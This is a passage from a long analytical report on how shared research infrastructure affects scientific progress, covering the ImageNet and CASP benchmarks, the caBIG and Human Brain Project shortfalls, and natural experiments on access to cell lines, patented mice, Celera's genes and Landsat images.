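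The main score, GDT_TS, measures how close the prediction is to the real structure. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that assessors take one carbon atom from each amino acid and calculate the percentage of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) The assessors then average the four percentages, so figures of 40, 70, 90 and 100 would give a score of 75.

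In 2016, the best team still typically scored only about 40 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, reached nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins, about as accurate as an experiment. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that it usually scored above 80 on the hardest ones, while the next best predictions scored below 60. One of the assessors said that the team, then known only as group 427, had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Cheating would have been difficult because the answers weren't public.

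DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on structures from the archive and also used databases of protein sequences from many species, which cheap DNA sequencing had made very large. Two positions in a protein that tend to change together as species evolve are probably close to each other in the folded shape, a clue other groups already used. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* also credits attention, a machine-learning technique in which a network learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another. DeepMind's rivals could use the same structures and sequences, so the data can't explain its lead over them. But without the data DeepMind would have had nothing to train on, and no team could have afforded its own $13 billion archive.

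### Why a common test speeds up a field

ImageNet and CASP share a design called the common task. Everyone gets the same public data, the organizers hold back a test, and a single score shows who did best. To explain why this works, the statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that some fields are reaching "frictionless reproducibility", where researchers can build on each other's work almost immediately. This requires shared data, shared code and open challenges. If a team wins with a new method, others can download it, confirm the score the same day and start improving it.

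Fields without these habits waste a lot of effort. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which recommends the approach to psychologists, cites a study that tried to rerun published analyses. The study found that 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses gave the same results.

A common test also helps outsiders. In 2012 many vision researchers considered neural networks outdated, and a committee of them might well have refused to fund AlexNet, but the ImageNet contest scored entries only on their answers. DeepMind was also a newcomer to protein science, and its researchers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper later shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2. Harwit found that physicists with new instruments made many of astronomy's discoveries, and a hidden test gives such newcomers a way to prove themselves quickly.

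The evidence for the common task here is two famous successes, which may make it look more effective than it is. Machine learning also got cheaper chips and far more money in the 2010s, so we can't tell how much of its progress was due to ImageNet. CASP ran for 26 years before AlphaFold2, so a good test does not guarantee quick progress.

### What can go wrong

A successful test can come to dominate a field. Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that machine-learning researchers were converging on a few benchmarks. Researchers who use a popular dataset can compare a new method with hundreds of others, which an unfamiliar dataset doesn't allow. Convenience matters too. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a set of medical records on diabetes among the Pima people that programmers have used thousands of times for practice because it is in a popular repository. Important problems may get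 little attention if no benchmark covers them.

Some concentration is unavoidable, because a test is only common if many people use it. Organizers can limit the damage by changing the test. ImageNet's organizers added a contest for locating an object in 2011 and one for finding every object in a scene in 2013. They also tried three ways of scoring the original contest and found that all three ranked the teams in the same order, so the choice among them did not affect who won.

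Wrong labels are another problem. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five mistakes, or 0.3%. That hardly matters when the best program gets 28% wrong, but it could account for more than a tenth of the errors once the best program gets only 2.25% wrong. The true rate may be higher. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, workers who went through the training images again confirmed only 86.7% of them, though some of the rest were surely correct images that a hurried worker skipped. Checkers also make mistakes. In an example from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a picture of a camel spider was labelled "tick", a program mistook it for a scorpion, and the paid checkers got it wrong too.

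ImageNet also had offensive labels, because WordNet's words for people include slurs. In 2019, ImageNet's builders decided to remove more than half of the categories for people. Li has since acknowledged that pictures from the internet show a mostly white, Western and often male world, as Steven Levy reports in the Wired article *Fei-Fei Li Started an AI Revolution by Seeing Like an Algorithm*. Such faults are hard to correct once a dataset is public. *Data and its (dis)contents* mentions a dataset that was taken down in June 2019 after reports about privacy, but copies stayed available and researchers kept publishing work based on them.

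The most serious objection is that scores can rise without much understanding. ImageNet's photographs are so tidy that the object covers the exact centre 84% of the time. One standard network in *Neglected Free Lunch* got 81.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right on its first guess but only 33% of sketches. In 2014 GoogLeNet's score was close to a person's. It was much better than the person at telling breeds of dog apart, but it often missed small or thin objects, which the person never did. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't show how the chain folds into it.

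Many users don't need the explanation. Crystallographers, for example, can give a predicted shape to software such as Phaser and use it as a starting point for interpreting their own X-ray data, so the test measured what they wanted. The objection has more force when people want to use a score to predict results in situations the test didn't cover, as they do when they test whether an AI system is safe to use.

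### What each field had agreed on beforehand

Vision researchers in 2010 agreed on what counted as a correct answer, since almost anyone can see whether a photograph shows a strawberry. They disagreed about methods, and many were wrong about which would work best. Protein scientists agreed that a structure is a list of atom positions, and they trusted X-ray experiments to find them. Neither group had to agree on a theory of how to reach the answers. So a field can adopt a common test before it settles its methods, provided that people can recognize success.

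ImageNet's builders could also leave out categories that people couldn't check. Li excluded abstract nouns such as "truth", and the organizers later dropped "New Zealand beach" because nobody could draw a box around one. Alignment researchers have less freedom, since they can't leave out honesty just because it is hard to label.

CASP suggests a partial way round this, because its organizers did not need to know the answers when they set the questions. A laboratory supplied the answers later. Alignment researchers could hold a similar contest by asking teams to predict how a model will behave in experiments that nobody has run yet, and then running the experiments. A team with a good interpretability method ought to beat one that only reads the model's past answers. The contest would still be limited to behaviour that the judges can recognize when it happens, which excludes lies about things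 no human can check.

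## The Human Brain Project and caBIG: infrastructure that fell short

Between 2004 and 2010 the US National Cancer Institute spent at least $350 million on caBIG, a program to build software for sharing cancer data, but few cancer researchers made much use of the software. Europe's Human Brain Project received about €607 million over ten years. Its founder had said it would simulate a human brain, but it did not. Like the genome project, both were attempts to build shared infrastructure for a whole field. A funder who looks only at the genome project, ImageNet and the Protein Data Bank will greatly overestimate how well such attempts turn out.

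### What caBIG was for

The Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid, or caBIG, was meant to help cancer researchers share and compare data. If one hospital records a tumour's stage as a code, another as a set of measurements, and a third only in a doctor's typed notes, a researcher comparing patients at all three has to translate the records by hand. caBIG's planners wanted to fix this with common vocabularies, free software for laboratories and clinical trials, and a network called caGRID that would let each cancer centre search the others' data.

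The institute's staff first visited 49 of the 61 cancer centres it recognized to ask what they needed, and the most common request by far was for help managing clinical trial data. The programme's regular budget rose from about $15 million in 2004 to more than $47 million in 2010, with another $87 million to $100 million from the economic stimulus. By 2011, the programme offered more than 70 software tools.

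In 2010 a new director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) began reviewing its largest programmes. A panel of eight scientists spent four months on caBIG and interviewed 59 people at 46 institutions. They published their findings in *An Assessment of the Impact of the NCI Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid* (2011). The panel had expected polarized opinions, but strong supporters and critics agreed on many points, including that the original goals were good and that most of the software had little effect on cancer research.

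### Tools that few people used

caGRID cost $9.8 million according to the review's summary, or at least $8.9 million according to its main text. Of the 51 centres that used any caBIG tools, only seven were running the infrastructure software, and 21 had no plans to. Even the University of Chicago, which had helped develop caGRID, reported not using it. A centre needed expert programmers to install it, and the design kept changing.

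Better software might not have helped much, because many centres didn't particularly want to share their data. Most investigators who adopted caBIG's tools used them only within one laboratory or a small group. Hospital rules also restricted the exchange of patient records. The panel complained that the programme had never properly defined what "data sharing" meant or which data researchers needed.

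Another tool, caArray, cost $9.3 million. It stored results from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Researchers could already use free databases such as GEO and ArrayExpress for this, and the programme's own support centre knew of only about a dozen serious caArray users. The panel thought a small part of the money could have paid for adding the missing features to existing tools. Biologists were also starting to replace microarrays with sequencing, so caArray would soon have been out of date.

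The programme spent much more, at least $50 million, on the clinical trial software the centres had asked for. Yet 60% to 70% of the centres used one of two commercial products, OnCore and Velos. caBIG's version was free, but the licence is a small part of what such software costs a hospital. The hospital also has to train its nurses and data managers and connect the system to its laboratory results and medical records. Of the 15 centres that were developers, adopters or working group members for this part of caBIG in 2004, only three were routinely using its trial software by the time of the review.

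This complicates the common advice that toolmakers should ask their users first. caBIG's managers did ask, and they put the most money into what people clearly said they wanted, which was trial software. The need was real, but the managers didn't check whether somebody else was already meeting it. Hospitals will pay for trial software and firms can charge them for it, so the public-goods argument for government funding was weak from the start.

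### What caught on

The tool that drew the most praise among those for laboratory research was GenePattern, a package for analysing genomic data. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts had already established it, and the cancer institute spent $1.8 million making it work with the rest of caBIG. Hospitals and universities also adopted caTissue, which keeps track of stored tissue samples. Two academic medical centres wrote it for about $5 million, and there was little commercial software for the job. (The institute also pressed centres to use caBIG tools and paid them to do so, which means that caTissue's popularity was not entirely spontaneous.)

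The National Cancer Institute panel observed that the more widely adopted research tools mostly grew out of academic projects that were already doing fairly well, while most of the tools caBIG started itself did worse and cost far more. Part of the explanation must be selection. A program that people outside the original laboratory already choose to use is more likely to succeed than one that exists only as a plan, so a funder who backs only programs already in use will have a good record even if the money adds little.

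In this case the money did seem to help. caBIG paid for bug fixes, documentation and training, and the panel believed most laboratories would have struggled to adopt the tools without this support. Firms didn't do this work themselves because they saw too small a market for most of the tools.

caBIG's most lasting contribution was probably its data standards. Earlier efforts had produced small communities that each promoted their own standard. caBIG brought them together to agree on common terms, and by 2011 most of the trial software in use at cancer centres had adopted its vocabularies, including the commercial products that had beaten caBIG's own. The people interviewed still complained that the process was slow and sometimes ignored good standards that already existed. But nobody could have sold a shared vocabulary, and no single centre could have imposed one on the others, so this was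 a much better use of public money than another program for managing trials.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Two large contractors, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC-Frederick, managed most of the work and handed out subcontracts. Management overhead came to at least $60 million, or 25% to 30% of the programme's spending. The panel calculated that the same sum would have given every cancer centre $200,000 a year for five years to buy software. The contractors also advised the board that set caBIG's direction, and the board had no outside members.

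caBIG's managers had avoided the institute's usual scientific review of new projects so that they could be "nimble". The panel concluded that outside advice might have prevented most of the programme's problems. In its view, contractors who understood technology but not cancer research had chosen the problems that excited them. The panel struggled to find a project built on caBIG that researchers could not have carried out with cheaper or existing software. In terms of the model of ideas and experiments, caGRID neither made experiments cheaper nor made new ones possible.

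The users could have reported that caBIG's tools didn't work, but they had a reason not to. The institute paid for staff at the centres to introduce the tools, and some of these staff also did some of their centre's ordinary computing work. A centre that complained might have lost a useful employee. Any funder who pays people to adopt a tool risks discouraging them from reporting its problems.

The National Cancer Institute's *Board of Scientific Advisors Minutes of Meeting* (2011) record ten criteria for judging caBIG projects, which an oversight committee presented in November 2011. They include a defined need, measures of success chosen in advance, a plan for upkeep, and enough value that people would adopt the product without incentives. The institute cut caBIG's funding by about a third, according to The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists. Daniel Masys, who chaired the oversight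 committee, still told the paper that "caBIG really works", especially in developing standards.

The review rests mostly on interviews, and the usage figures the programme supplied were unreliable. One table showed eight centres using its clinical data tools and another showed 15. Still, supporters and critics described the same failings, so they are probably right. It is less clear what caBIG can teach immature fields. Cancer centres could say what they needed, but the programme failed for reasons that had little to do with a lack of agreement about cancer.

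### The promise to simulate a brain

The Human Brain Project is a closer match for an immature field, since neuroscience still has no general theory. Its founder, Henry Markram, was a respected experimental neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In a 2009 talk, he proposed to simulate the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a supercomputer. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* quotes him as saying, "We can do it within 10 years." He hoped the simulation would explain brain diseases and replace some animal experiments.

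Markram wanted to collect detailed data on the brain's molecules and cells and build the simulation from the bottom up. Since 2005 he had led a smaller effort of this kind, the Blue Brain Project, which simulated a small column of cells from a rat's brain. Critics replied that a perfect copy of the brain would explain little about memory or emotion, just as copying a computer atom by atom would tell you little about its software.

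The project also had to decide which features of the brain to simulate. Neurons send one another electrical pulses called spikes, but they also respond to chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, and they interact with other kinds of cell. Frégnac (2023) writes in *Flagship Afterthoughts* that after ten years, neuroscientists still hadn't decided whether spikes alone could yield useful simulations. Without a theory, a neuroscientist who leaves out a chemical can't tell whether it was part of the mechanism, which is the difficulty Kuhn described with the pendulum.

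In 2009 the European Commission began planning a competition for "flagship" projects worth about €1 billion each, largely because it feared that European industry was falling behind in computing. An anonymous jury of 25 experts, including at least one neuroscientist, picked the Human Brain Project and a project on the material graphene from six finalists. Christoph Ebell, who later became the brain project's executive director, said that with so much money at stake, people kept promising more and then repeating one another's promises. According to Frégnac, who took part in the brain project's first phase, most participants never expected to simulate a whole brain in ten years.

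### The revolt and the new management

The project began in October 2013 and was in trouble within a year. Its executive committee, made up of Markram and two colleagues, cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies abilities such as memory and language. A network of 18 laboratories left the project. In July 2014, neuroscientists attacked the project's science and management in an open letter to the Commission and threatened to boycott the project. More than 150 people signed the letter at first, and the number soon passed 800.

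The project's board agreed to mediation that October under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany, according to slides the Human Brain Project (2015) prepared for its funders. All but two of the 27 scientists on the mediation committee sided with the critics on almost every point. They found that Markram and two others controlled how money was distributed among 112 institutions, and that some of it went to their own projects. Markram also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. The committee wanted cognitive neuroscience back in the core programme. It also asked the directors to break the simulation into smaller parts, as Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports.

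The board voted to disband the executive committee on 26 February 2015 (Physics Today, *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*, 2015), and a larger board took over. The project restored the cognitive research and made every group, including Markram's, reapply for money every two years. Its leadership later moved to Jülich. By the end, its scientists wrote that a full replica of the brain was neither achievable nor clearly useful.

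The Human Brain Project increasingly focused on EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can find brain atlases, datasets and simulation software and use them on supercomputers. Even some of the project's critics had supported this part of it. The shift had begun with the project's contract with the European Commission, which Frégnac reports put more weight on databases and computing than the winning proposal had.

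American neuroscientists had similar doubts about the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in April 2013. The National Institute of Mental Health put it on hold while 15 experts held public workshops for a year. They decided to develop better instruments for recording and stimulating the brain, with many teams competing for grants. The BRAIN Initiative and the Human Brain Project began at about the same time in the same unsettled field, but the BRAIN Initiative avoided a revolt. It had consulted its critics and had not committed itself to a single theory or simulation. The comparison is useful for understanding how to keep a field's support, but it doesn't show which project taught neuroscientists more.

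### Two verdicts

Five experts assessed the finished project for the Commission. Their report, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), calls the results "impressive" and credits the project with establishing a new field of digital neuroscience. The experts count more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies, and they praise the project's three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, its computers modelled on networks of neurons, and its software that builds a simplified model of an individual patient's brain. A trial in 11 French hospitals was using such models to help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. When the project ended, EBRAINS had about 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions, and the project had exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets.

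Frégnac found the results disappointing for the money. He agrees that the technology improved remarkably and that the epilepsy work was an impressive success, but he thinks the main concepts of brain science hardly changed. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he says in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 article from *Nature*. Fred Wolf, a theorist who left the project after signing the open letter, told the same reporter he would expect ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough, but it hadn't. David Hansel, a neuroscientist from outside the project, said it never had a list of reasonable questions to answer.

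These verdicts can be reconciled because they judge the project by different standards. Pipa and colleagues describe its objective as building a computing infrastructure for neuroscience, and it did build one. Its critics ask whether the infrastructure led to new ideas, and the assessment offers much less evidence on that. Several of the project's performance targets concerned how many institutions used EBRAINS or gave it data, and a platform could meet those without changing what anyone thinks about the brain. The user figures also come from the project itself. The critics' case has limits too, since Frégnac says he never used the platforms, and new ideas may take longer than ten years to arrive. But for anyone who hopes that tools will start a feedback loop, the critics' question is the important one, and so far their answer looks closer to the truth.

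Frégnac also writes that the project put much of its effort into storing and analysing existing results, and that some governments began to suggest laboratories already had enough data. But different laboratories had recorded their data under different conditions, and often nobody could reconstruct the details later. The early histories of electricity had similar gaps. Some of the project's scientists filled gaps with simulated data, which Frégnac considers risky because it may reveal more about the model than about the brain.

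The parts of the Human Brain Project that worked best tended to predate it. The idea behind its software for modelling patients' brains dates from 2008. *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, a defence of the project by one of its participants, describes a group of European laboratories that had been developing brain-like computers under a series of earlier grants. They brought this work into the project and continued it almost unchanged. caBIG's most popular research tools had a similar history.

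Sources disagree even about the project's cost. The project was promised €1 billion and, according to the *Nature* article, received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding. EBRAINS's *EOSC Federation Build-Up Phase Project Charter* (2026) puts the EU's share at about €1 billion, which seems to be the original promise. The €406 million figure is the most believable, since the Commission had always expected member states and other institutions to pay a large part of the cost.

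### EBRAINS since the project ended

The Commission turned down EBRAINS's first application for €38 million in March 2023, then reopened the call and accepted a second application. The grant of €37,995,292 runs from January 2024 through December 2026. Halfway through the grant period, EBRAINS reported more than 120 new datasets. In February 2026 it listed 1,128 datasets, 258 software tools and 16,000 registered users.

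The charter also calls these 16,000 registered users "active", though many people register for a website and never come back. caBIG's managers made a similar mistake when they reported figures that probably overstated how much people used their tools. A better measure is the number of people using the brain atlas each month, which was about 1,500 in 2024. That is a respectable audience for a specialist resource, but small for a project this expensive.

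The platform still has no permanent funding. It depends on fees from its national members and a series of EU grants, according to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects. The European Research Executive Agency's *RIs services to support health research, accelerate the green transition* sets aside €32 million for the next round. Applicants were due to hear the result in October 2026, but the new work is not due to start until June 2027, five months after the current grant runs out. EBRAINS also has €1.4 million to plan a more stable legal and financial structure, which it hopes to have in place for 2029. UniProt and FlyBase, which biologists had relied on for decades, have had similar trouble paying for upkeep.

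### Five projects compared

The table sets these two projects beside the three more successful ones.

| Feature | Human Genome Project | ImageNet | Protein Data Bank | caBIG | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed unit of measurement | Yes: letters of DNA | Yes: correctly labelled images | Yes: positions of atoms | No: "data sharing" left undefined | No: no agreement on what to simulate |
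| Prior working prototype | Yes: Sanger sequencing | Yes: smaller image collections | Yes: structures that laboratories had already solved | For some tools | For some parts, including a simulated piece of rat brain |
| Users involved early | Yes, though some biologists objected | No: most colleagues were working on algorithms | Yes: they supplied the data | Yes, but the tools often didn't suit them | Some, but many left or protested |
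| Outside scientific review | Yes | Reviewers rejected its federal grant applications | Of individual structures, when laboratories published them | Not until 2010 | Yes, but by an anonymous jury with few neuroscientists |
| Measurable target | Yes: the full sequence, with at most one error in 10,000 letters | Yes, once the contest began in 2010 | Not for the archive; CASP added one in 1994 | Software to deliver, but no measure of benefit to research | A whole brain in ten years, with no agreed test of success |

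The first row fits the outcomes best, because all three successful projects had an agreed unit and the other two did not. ImageNet did well with little early support from its users and none from the reviewers of its grant applications, so neither kind of support can be essential.

However, five projects are far too few to show which feature mattered. If you tossed a coin to decide whether each project had some feature, the results would match all five outcomes one time in 32. With five unrelated features, the chance that at least one would match is about 15%, and with 50 it is about 80%. Real features also tend to occur together. For example, a project without an agreed unit can hardly have a measurable target, so the table can't separate the effects of the two.

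These five are also famous for going very well or very badly. A list of ordinary projects might include many that had an agreed unit and still failed. caArray is a small example, since biologists had well-established ways of measuring gene activity but mostly ignored the tool.

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each project ended, which can bias the entries. caBIG's managers could have claimed a unit of measurement, since they counted more than 145 computers and databases connected to their grid, and Markram could have counted simulated neurons. Those units are easy to dismiss now that the projects have disappointed people. The outcomes are also debatable, and if Pipa and colleagues are right that the Human Brain Project succeeded, the first row no longer fits the pattern.

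## Natural experiments on access to research tools

Economists can't tell how much a tool adds to research from a handful of famous projects, because good tools and good research tend to occur together. For example, biologists may cite papers linked to cells in a public repository more than other papers simply because the repository collects cells from the best work. But if an outside event opens access to some tools and not to similar ones, economists can measure how research using the first group changed and subtract the change for the second. This removes the effect of any lasting difference in quality between the two groups.

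Suppose other researchers cite a paper 10 times a year before its cells move to a repository and 18 times a year afterwards, while citations to a similar paper rise from 5 to 6 a year. The similar paper's 20% rise suggests that the first would have reached 12 without the move. The estimated effect of the move is the other six citations a year, a 50% increase.

### Cell lines that changed hands

Furman and Stern applied this method to the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), the non-profit repository that kept the Yellowstone microbe. Three collections of cells moved there for reasons unrelated to how useful the cells were. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering gave up theirs in the early 1980s because of budget pressure, and the third began moving in 1994, when the scientist who ran it left the National Cancer Institute. Furman and Stern traced 108 articles that had described or used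 these cells and matched each with the article closest in subject that they could find in the same journal and year.

After the move, citations to the 108 articles rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model. The articles had about twice as many citations as their matches for reasons unrelated to the move, so a simple comparison would have greatly overstated the repository's effect. The increase grew from about 40% in the first years to more than 125% after ten years, when most biology papers are rarely cited. There was no clear upward trend before the move.

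Biologists could already get these cells from the old collections, so the boost must have come from more than access. ATCC checks that cells are correctly labeled, which matters in a field where many samples have turned out to be Henrietta Lacks's cancer cells. MIT News' *How research goes viral* puts the boost at 116% for articles in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading ones. That fits the idea that the checking mattered, because readers have less reason to trust a result from an obscure journal. Price seems to have mattered too, since Furman and Stern found in a 2006 draft that more expensive cells got a smaller boost.

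ATCC's catalogue names an article for each material, so biologists might have started citing that article instead of another about the same cells. But closely related articles by the same scientists also gained citations, which suggests the extra interest was real. A coincidence of timing is harder to rule out, because 102 of the 108 articles belong to the two collections that moved in the early 1980s. If tumour researchers became more interested in those cells around then, the estimated effect of ATCC would include that change. Comparison with the matched articles should remove some of this bias, but probably not all.

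### Citations per dollar

Furman and Stern then asked whether a funder would get more citations by paying for another research project or by depositing a finished project's materials in a repository. An earlier study of American universities had found that even the top ten biology departments spent about $2,400 on research for each citation, or $2,887 in 2002 dollars. Depositing a material cost at most about $10,000. Furman and Stern assumed that a deposit increased citations by 67.7%, which is near the bottom of their range, and counted only five years of citations.

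| Article whose material goes into the repository | Citations in five years without the deposit | Extra citations from the deposit | Cost per extra citation | Advantage over a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a biology department outside the top ten | 14.3 | 9.7 | $1,031 | 2.8 times |
| From a top-ten biology department | 24.6 | 16.7 | $599 | 4.8 times |
| One of the 108 in the study | about 60 | 41.0 | $244 | 11.8 times |

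So a deposit is roughly three to twelve times cheaper per citation than a grant. Furman and Stern (2007) reached nearly the same range in *A Penny for your Quotes?*, using slightly different figures. MIT News reports only that repositories cut the cost by a factor of ten, which applies to materials as sought-after as those in the study. The factor of three is a better guide for ordinary materials, but even that assumes a deposit would boost their citations by the same percentage as it did for these tumour cells. This assumption has some support, because the boost was larger for articles with middling citations before the move than for the most cited. The calculation also has room for error. For an article with 14.3 citations, a deposit would still match a grant on cost per citation if the boost were only 24%.

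Furman and Stern call the comparison speculative, and it would be of limited use even if the numbers were accurate. A repository can only store cells that somebody's grant has paid to create, and grants also train scientists and produce findings that are useful even if nobody orders a sample. The comparison is therefore good evidence that biology funders were spending too little on repositories at the time, but it doesn't show how to divide a whole budget. It is even less useful for a tool that doesn't exist yet, because the $10,000 covers storing a proven material, not failed attempts to make one.

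### Mice under patent

Murray and colleagues studied two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch a chosen gene on or off in one type of tissue, and oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. DuPont controlled the patents on both and demanded that even academics buy costly licences and share the income from later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the NIH that let the Jackson Laboratory, a supplier of research mice, distribute both kinds of mice to non-profit institutions under a simple licence.

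*Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016), a set of lecture slides by a coauthor of the study, gives detailed results. The team compared 130 articles describing the restricted mice with 2,041 describing mice that DuPont's patents did not cover. After the agreements, citations to the first group rose by about 30% relative to the second. The rise was 47% for Cre-lox mice, which had been very hard to get, and 27% for oncomice, which academics could already obtain informally. The effect was larger where the barrier had been higher, as expected if access was the cause. But only 28 of the articles were about Cre-lox mice, so the 47% estimate could easily be some way off.

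The size of the immediate effect is also uncertain. When the team allowed the two groups to follow different trends, citations jumped by about 15% at first and then grew by an extra 5% a year. The gradual growth may reflect how long it takes to order and breed mice, run an experiment and publish it.

Defenders of strong patents could reply that easier access will lead to fewer new tools, because inventors will expect to earn less. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. This is reassuring about tools that academics make for their own research, but companies that develop tools for profit might react differently.

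### Genes that Celera read first

Celera, the Human Genome Project's private rival, published a draft genome in 2001. It included 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that the public project had not yet sequenced. Celera controlled the data on these genes through contracts until the public project sequenced them in 2002 or 2003. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research but could not share them, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on them had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies knew the same data would soon be free, but they paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access because, according to Craig Venter, who led Celera, they "didn't want to wait for it."

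In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) studied the effect of these contracts by counting the papers that linked each gene to a disease or other trait and checking whether any laboratory offered a genetic test that used the gene. By 2009, Celera genes had an average of 1.2 such papers each, compared with 2.1 for the other genes that became known in 2001. Laboratories used 3.0% of the Celera genes in tests and 5.4% of the others.

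That comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical importance, such as the gene involved in Huntington's disease. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time. While Celera's contracts covered a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year on it, a drop of about 45% relative to the average gene.

Another test used only Celera's genes, 1,047 of which became public in 2002 and 635 in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict when it became public, so the two groups should have been equally promising. The number of papers on each group rose in the year it became public. But the 2003 group stayed about a year behind in the share of genes that scientists had linked to a trait, and it had not caught up by the end of the data. The extra year of restriction seems to have caused this lasting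 delay.

Overall, Williams estimates that the contracts reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The price of the data can't explain all of this, since academics did not have to pay for non-commercial use. A likely reason is that companies feared having to negotiate after they had spent money developing a test, when Celera could demand more.

None of this shows that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 and moved the date up to 2003 after Celera began competing with it. If competition sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, that could outweigh the delay on 6% of the genes. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment might have served society better than the contracts. A government or foundation could have bought Celera's data and released them immediately. Funders could do the same with any privately owned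 tool that has already proved useful.

### Cheaper satellite images

The largest estimates come from Landsat, whose images became cheaper, and legal to share, when the US government took the programme back in 1995. Landsat divides the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across, and because of clouds and technical faults, it had many more good images of some blocks than of others. Nagaraj and colleagues used these differences to measure the effect of the change, because cheaper access should help most where there are plenty of images to buy.

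The team used software to find the places mentioned in about 24,000 publications. After 1995, the number of papers about well-covered blocks tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. Highly cited papers were rare, with only about two for every thousand blocks in an average year, so the sixfold rise is less impressive than it sounds. The chance of any publication about a given block in a given year rose by about half.

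Landsat papers might also have increased because science was growing quickly in China and elsewhere, and because the internet was spreading. But the results held up when the team left out China, and Landsat papers grew faster than other papers on the Earth and environment. The lower price and sharing both began in 1995, so the study can't separate their effects. Sharing may well have mattered more, since five laboratories that split the new price of $2,500 an image would each pay $500. Access became easier again in 1999 and 2001, which may explain some of the threefold rise. The images became free in 2008, and *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* describes substantial increases in downloads, although people may download a free image and never use it.

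### Reading the sizes together

These estimates range from 20% to a tripling, but they measure different things. Citing an old paper takes much less work than writing a new one about a forest. For a tool that becomes easier to get, the figures for mice and Celera's genes, roughly 20% to 50%, are probably a better guide than the figure for Landsat.

Even these estimates may overstate how much research the tools added. Suppose ten laboratories switch from an unrestricted mouse to one that DuPont has just released. They do the same amount of research as before, but citations shift from the first mouse to the second, and a comparison of the two counts each shifted citation twice. Williams calculates that there would have been about 1,400 more papers if Celera's genes had attracted as much research as the rest, but some of the scientists who would have written them were presumably writing about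 other genes or topics instead. Furman and Stern looked for this kind of switching and found no sign of it, but it is harder to rule out in the other studies.

All these tools were also known to be useful before the outside event. Landsat had been taking pictures for more than twenty years, and the articles about ATCC's new cells were already well cited. The studies therefore measure the benefit of opening up a tool that people want, not the average benefit of building one. caArray was free from the beginning, and hardly anyone used it. Economists are unlikely to study the release of a tool like that, because there would be little effect to measure.

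### Newcomers and new topics

A field short of ideas needs work on new questions, not just more papers on its old ones, and the evidence that shared tools help with this is more encouraging. After the cells moved to ATCC, the number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98%. Citations from papers that spanned several subjects more than doubled, while citations from single-subject papers fell slightly. This suggests that the repository did more than help specialists do their usual work faster, which should also have raised citations from single-subject papers.

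The pattern is similar for the mice. Aghion's slides report that citations rose by 38% among senior authors who had never cited the mouse before, and by 14% among those who had, though the smaller rise could be chance. Papers with keywords that were new for a given mouse increased by 26%, while papers with only familiar keywords did not increase. But when the team allowed for different trends, the immediate jump in papers with new keywords shrank to 13% and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so this change too seems to have been gradual.

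With Landsat, the newcomers were often scientists at lower-ranked universities or in poorer countries. Papers by people who had not used the images before 1995 covered 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat paper had studied, compared with 1,965 for papers that included an established user. Newcomers published more papers, but even after accounting for that, they were 15% more likely to study a new place. They also introduced more new words per paper, 2.49 compared with 1.73. Some of these words came from research on a freshwater snail that spreads the disease schistosomiasis in China's Sichuan province, which Western users of Landsat might never have thought to study.

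Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that better access made Landsat research more diverse. But their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on the number of papers, because they tracked the new places and topics over time without comparing well-covered blocks with the others. Still, it is hard to explain why so many scientists from new places began using Landsat at that time if access played no part.

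In 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox video game console. The electronics company Adafruit offered $2,000 to the first person to make it work with an ordinary computer, according to Digital Trends' *Has the Kinect already been hacked?*. Somebody soon did, which gave researchers a cheap way to track movement in three dimensions. A Microsoft director told Scientific American that the company was "perfectly comfortable" with hobbyists using the data.

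Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, examined how cheap motion sensors changed research teams. The sensors reduced the need for a motion-sensing specialist. Specialists from other areas joined the research, usually by working with generalists, people whose knowledge spans several areas. This suggests that a lower price may not be enough to bring in outsiders, who may also need a collaborator who can connect their problem to the new tool. However, the evidence is about who worked with whom, and a more varied team does not necessarily have better ideas.

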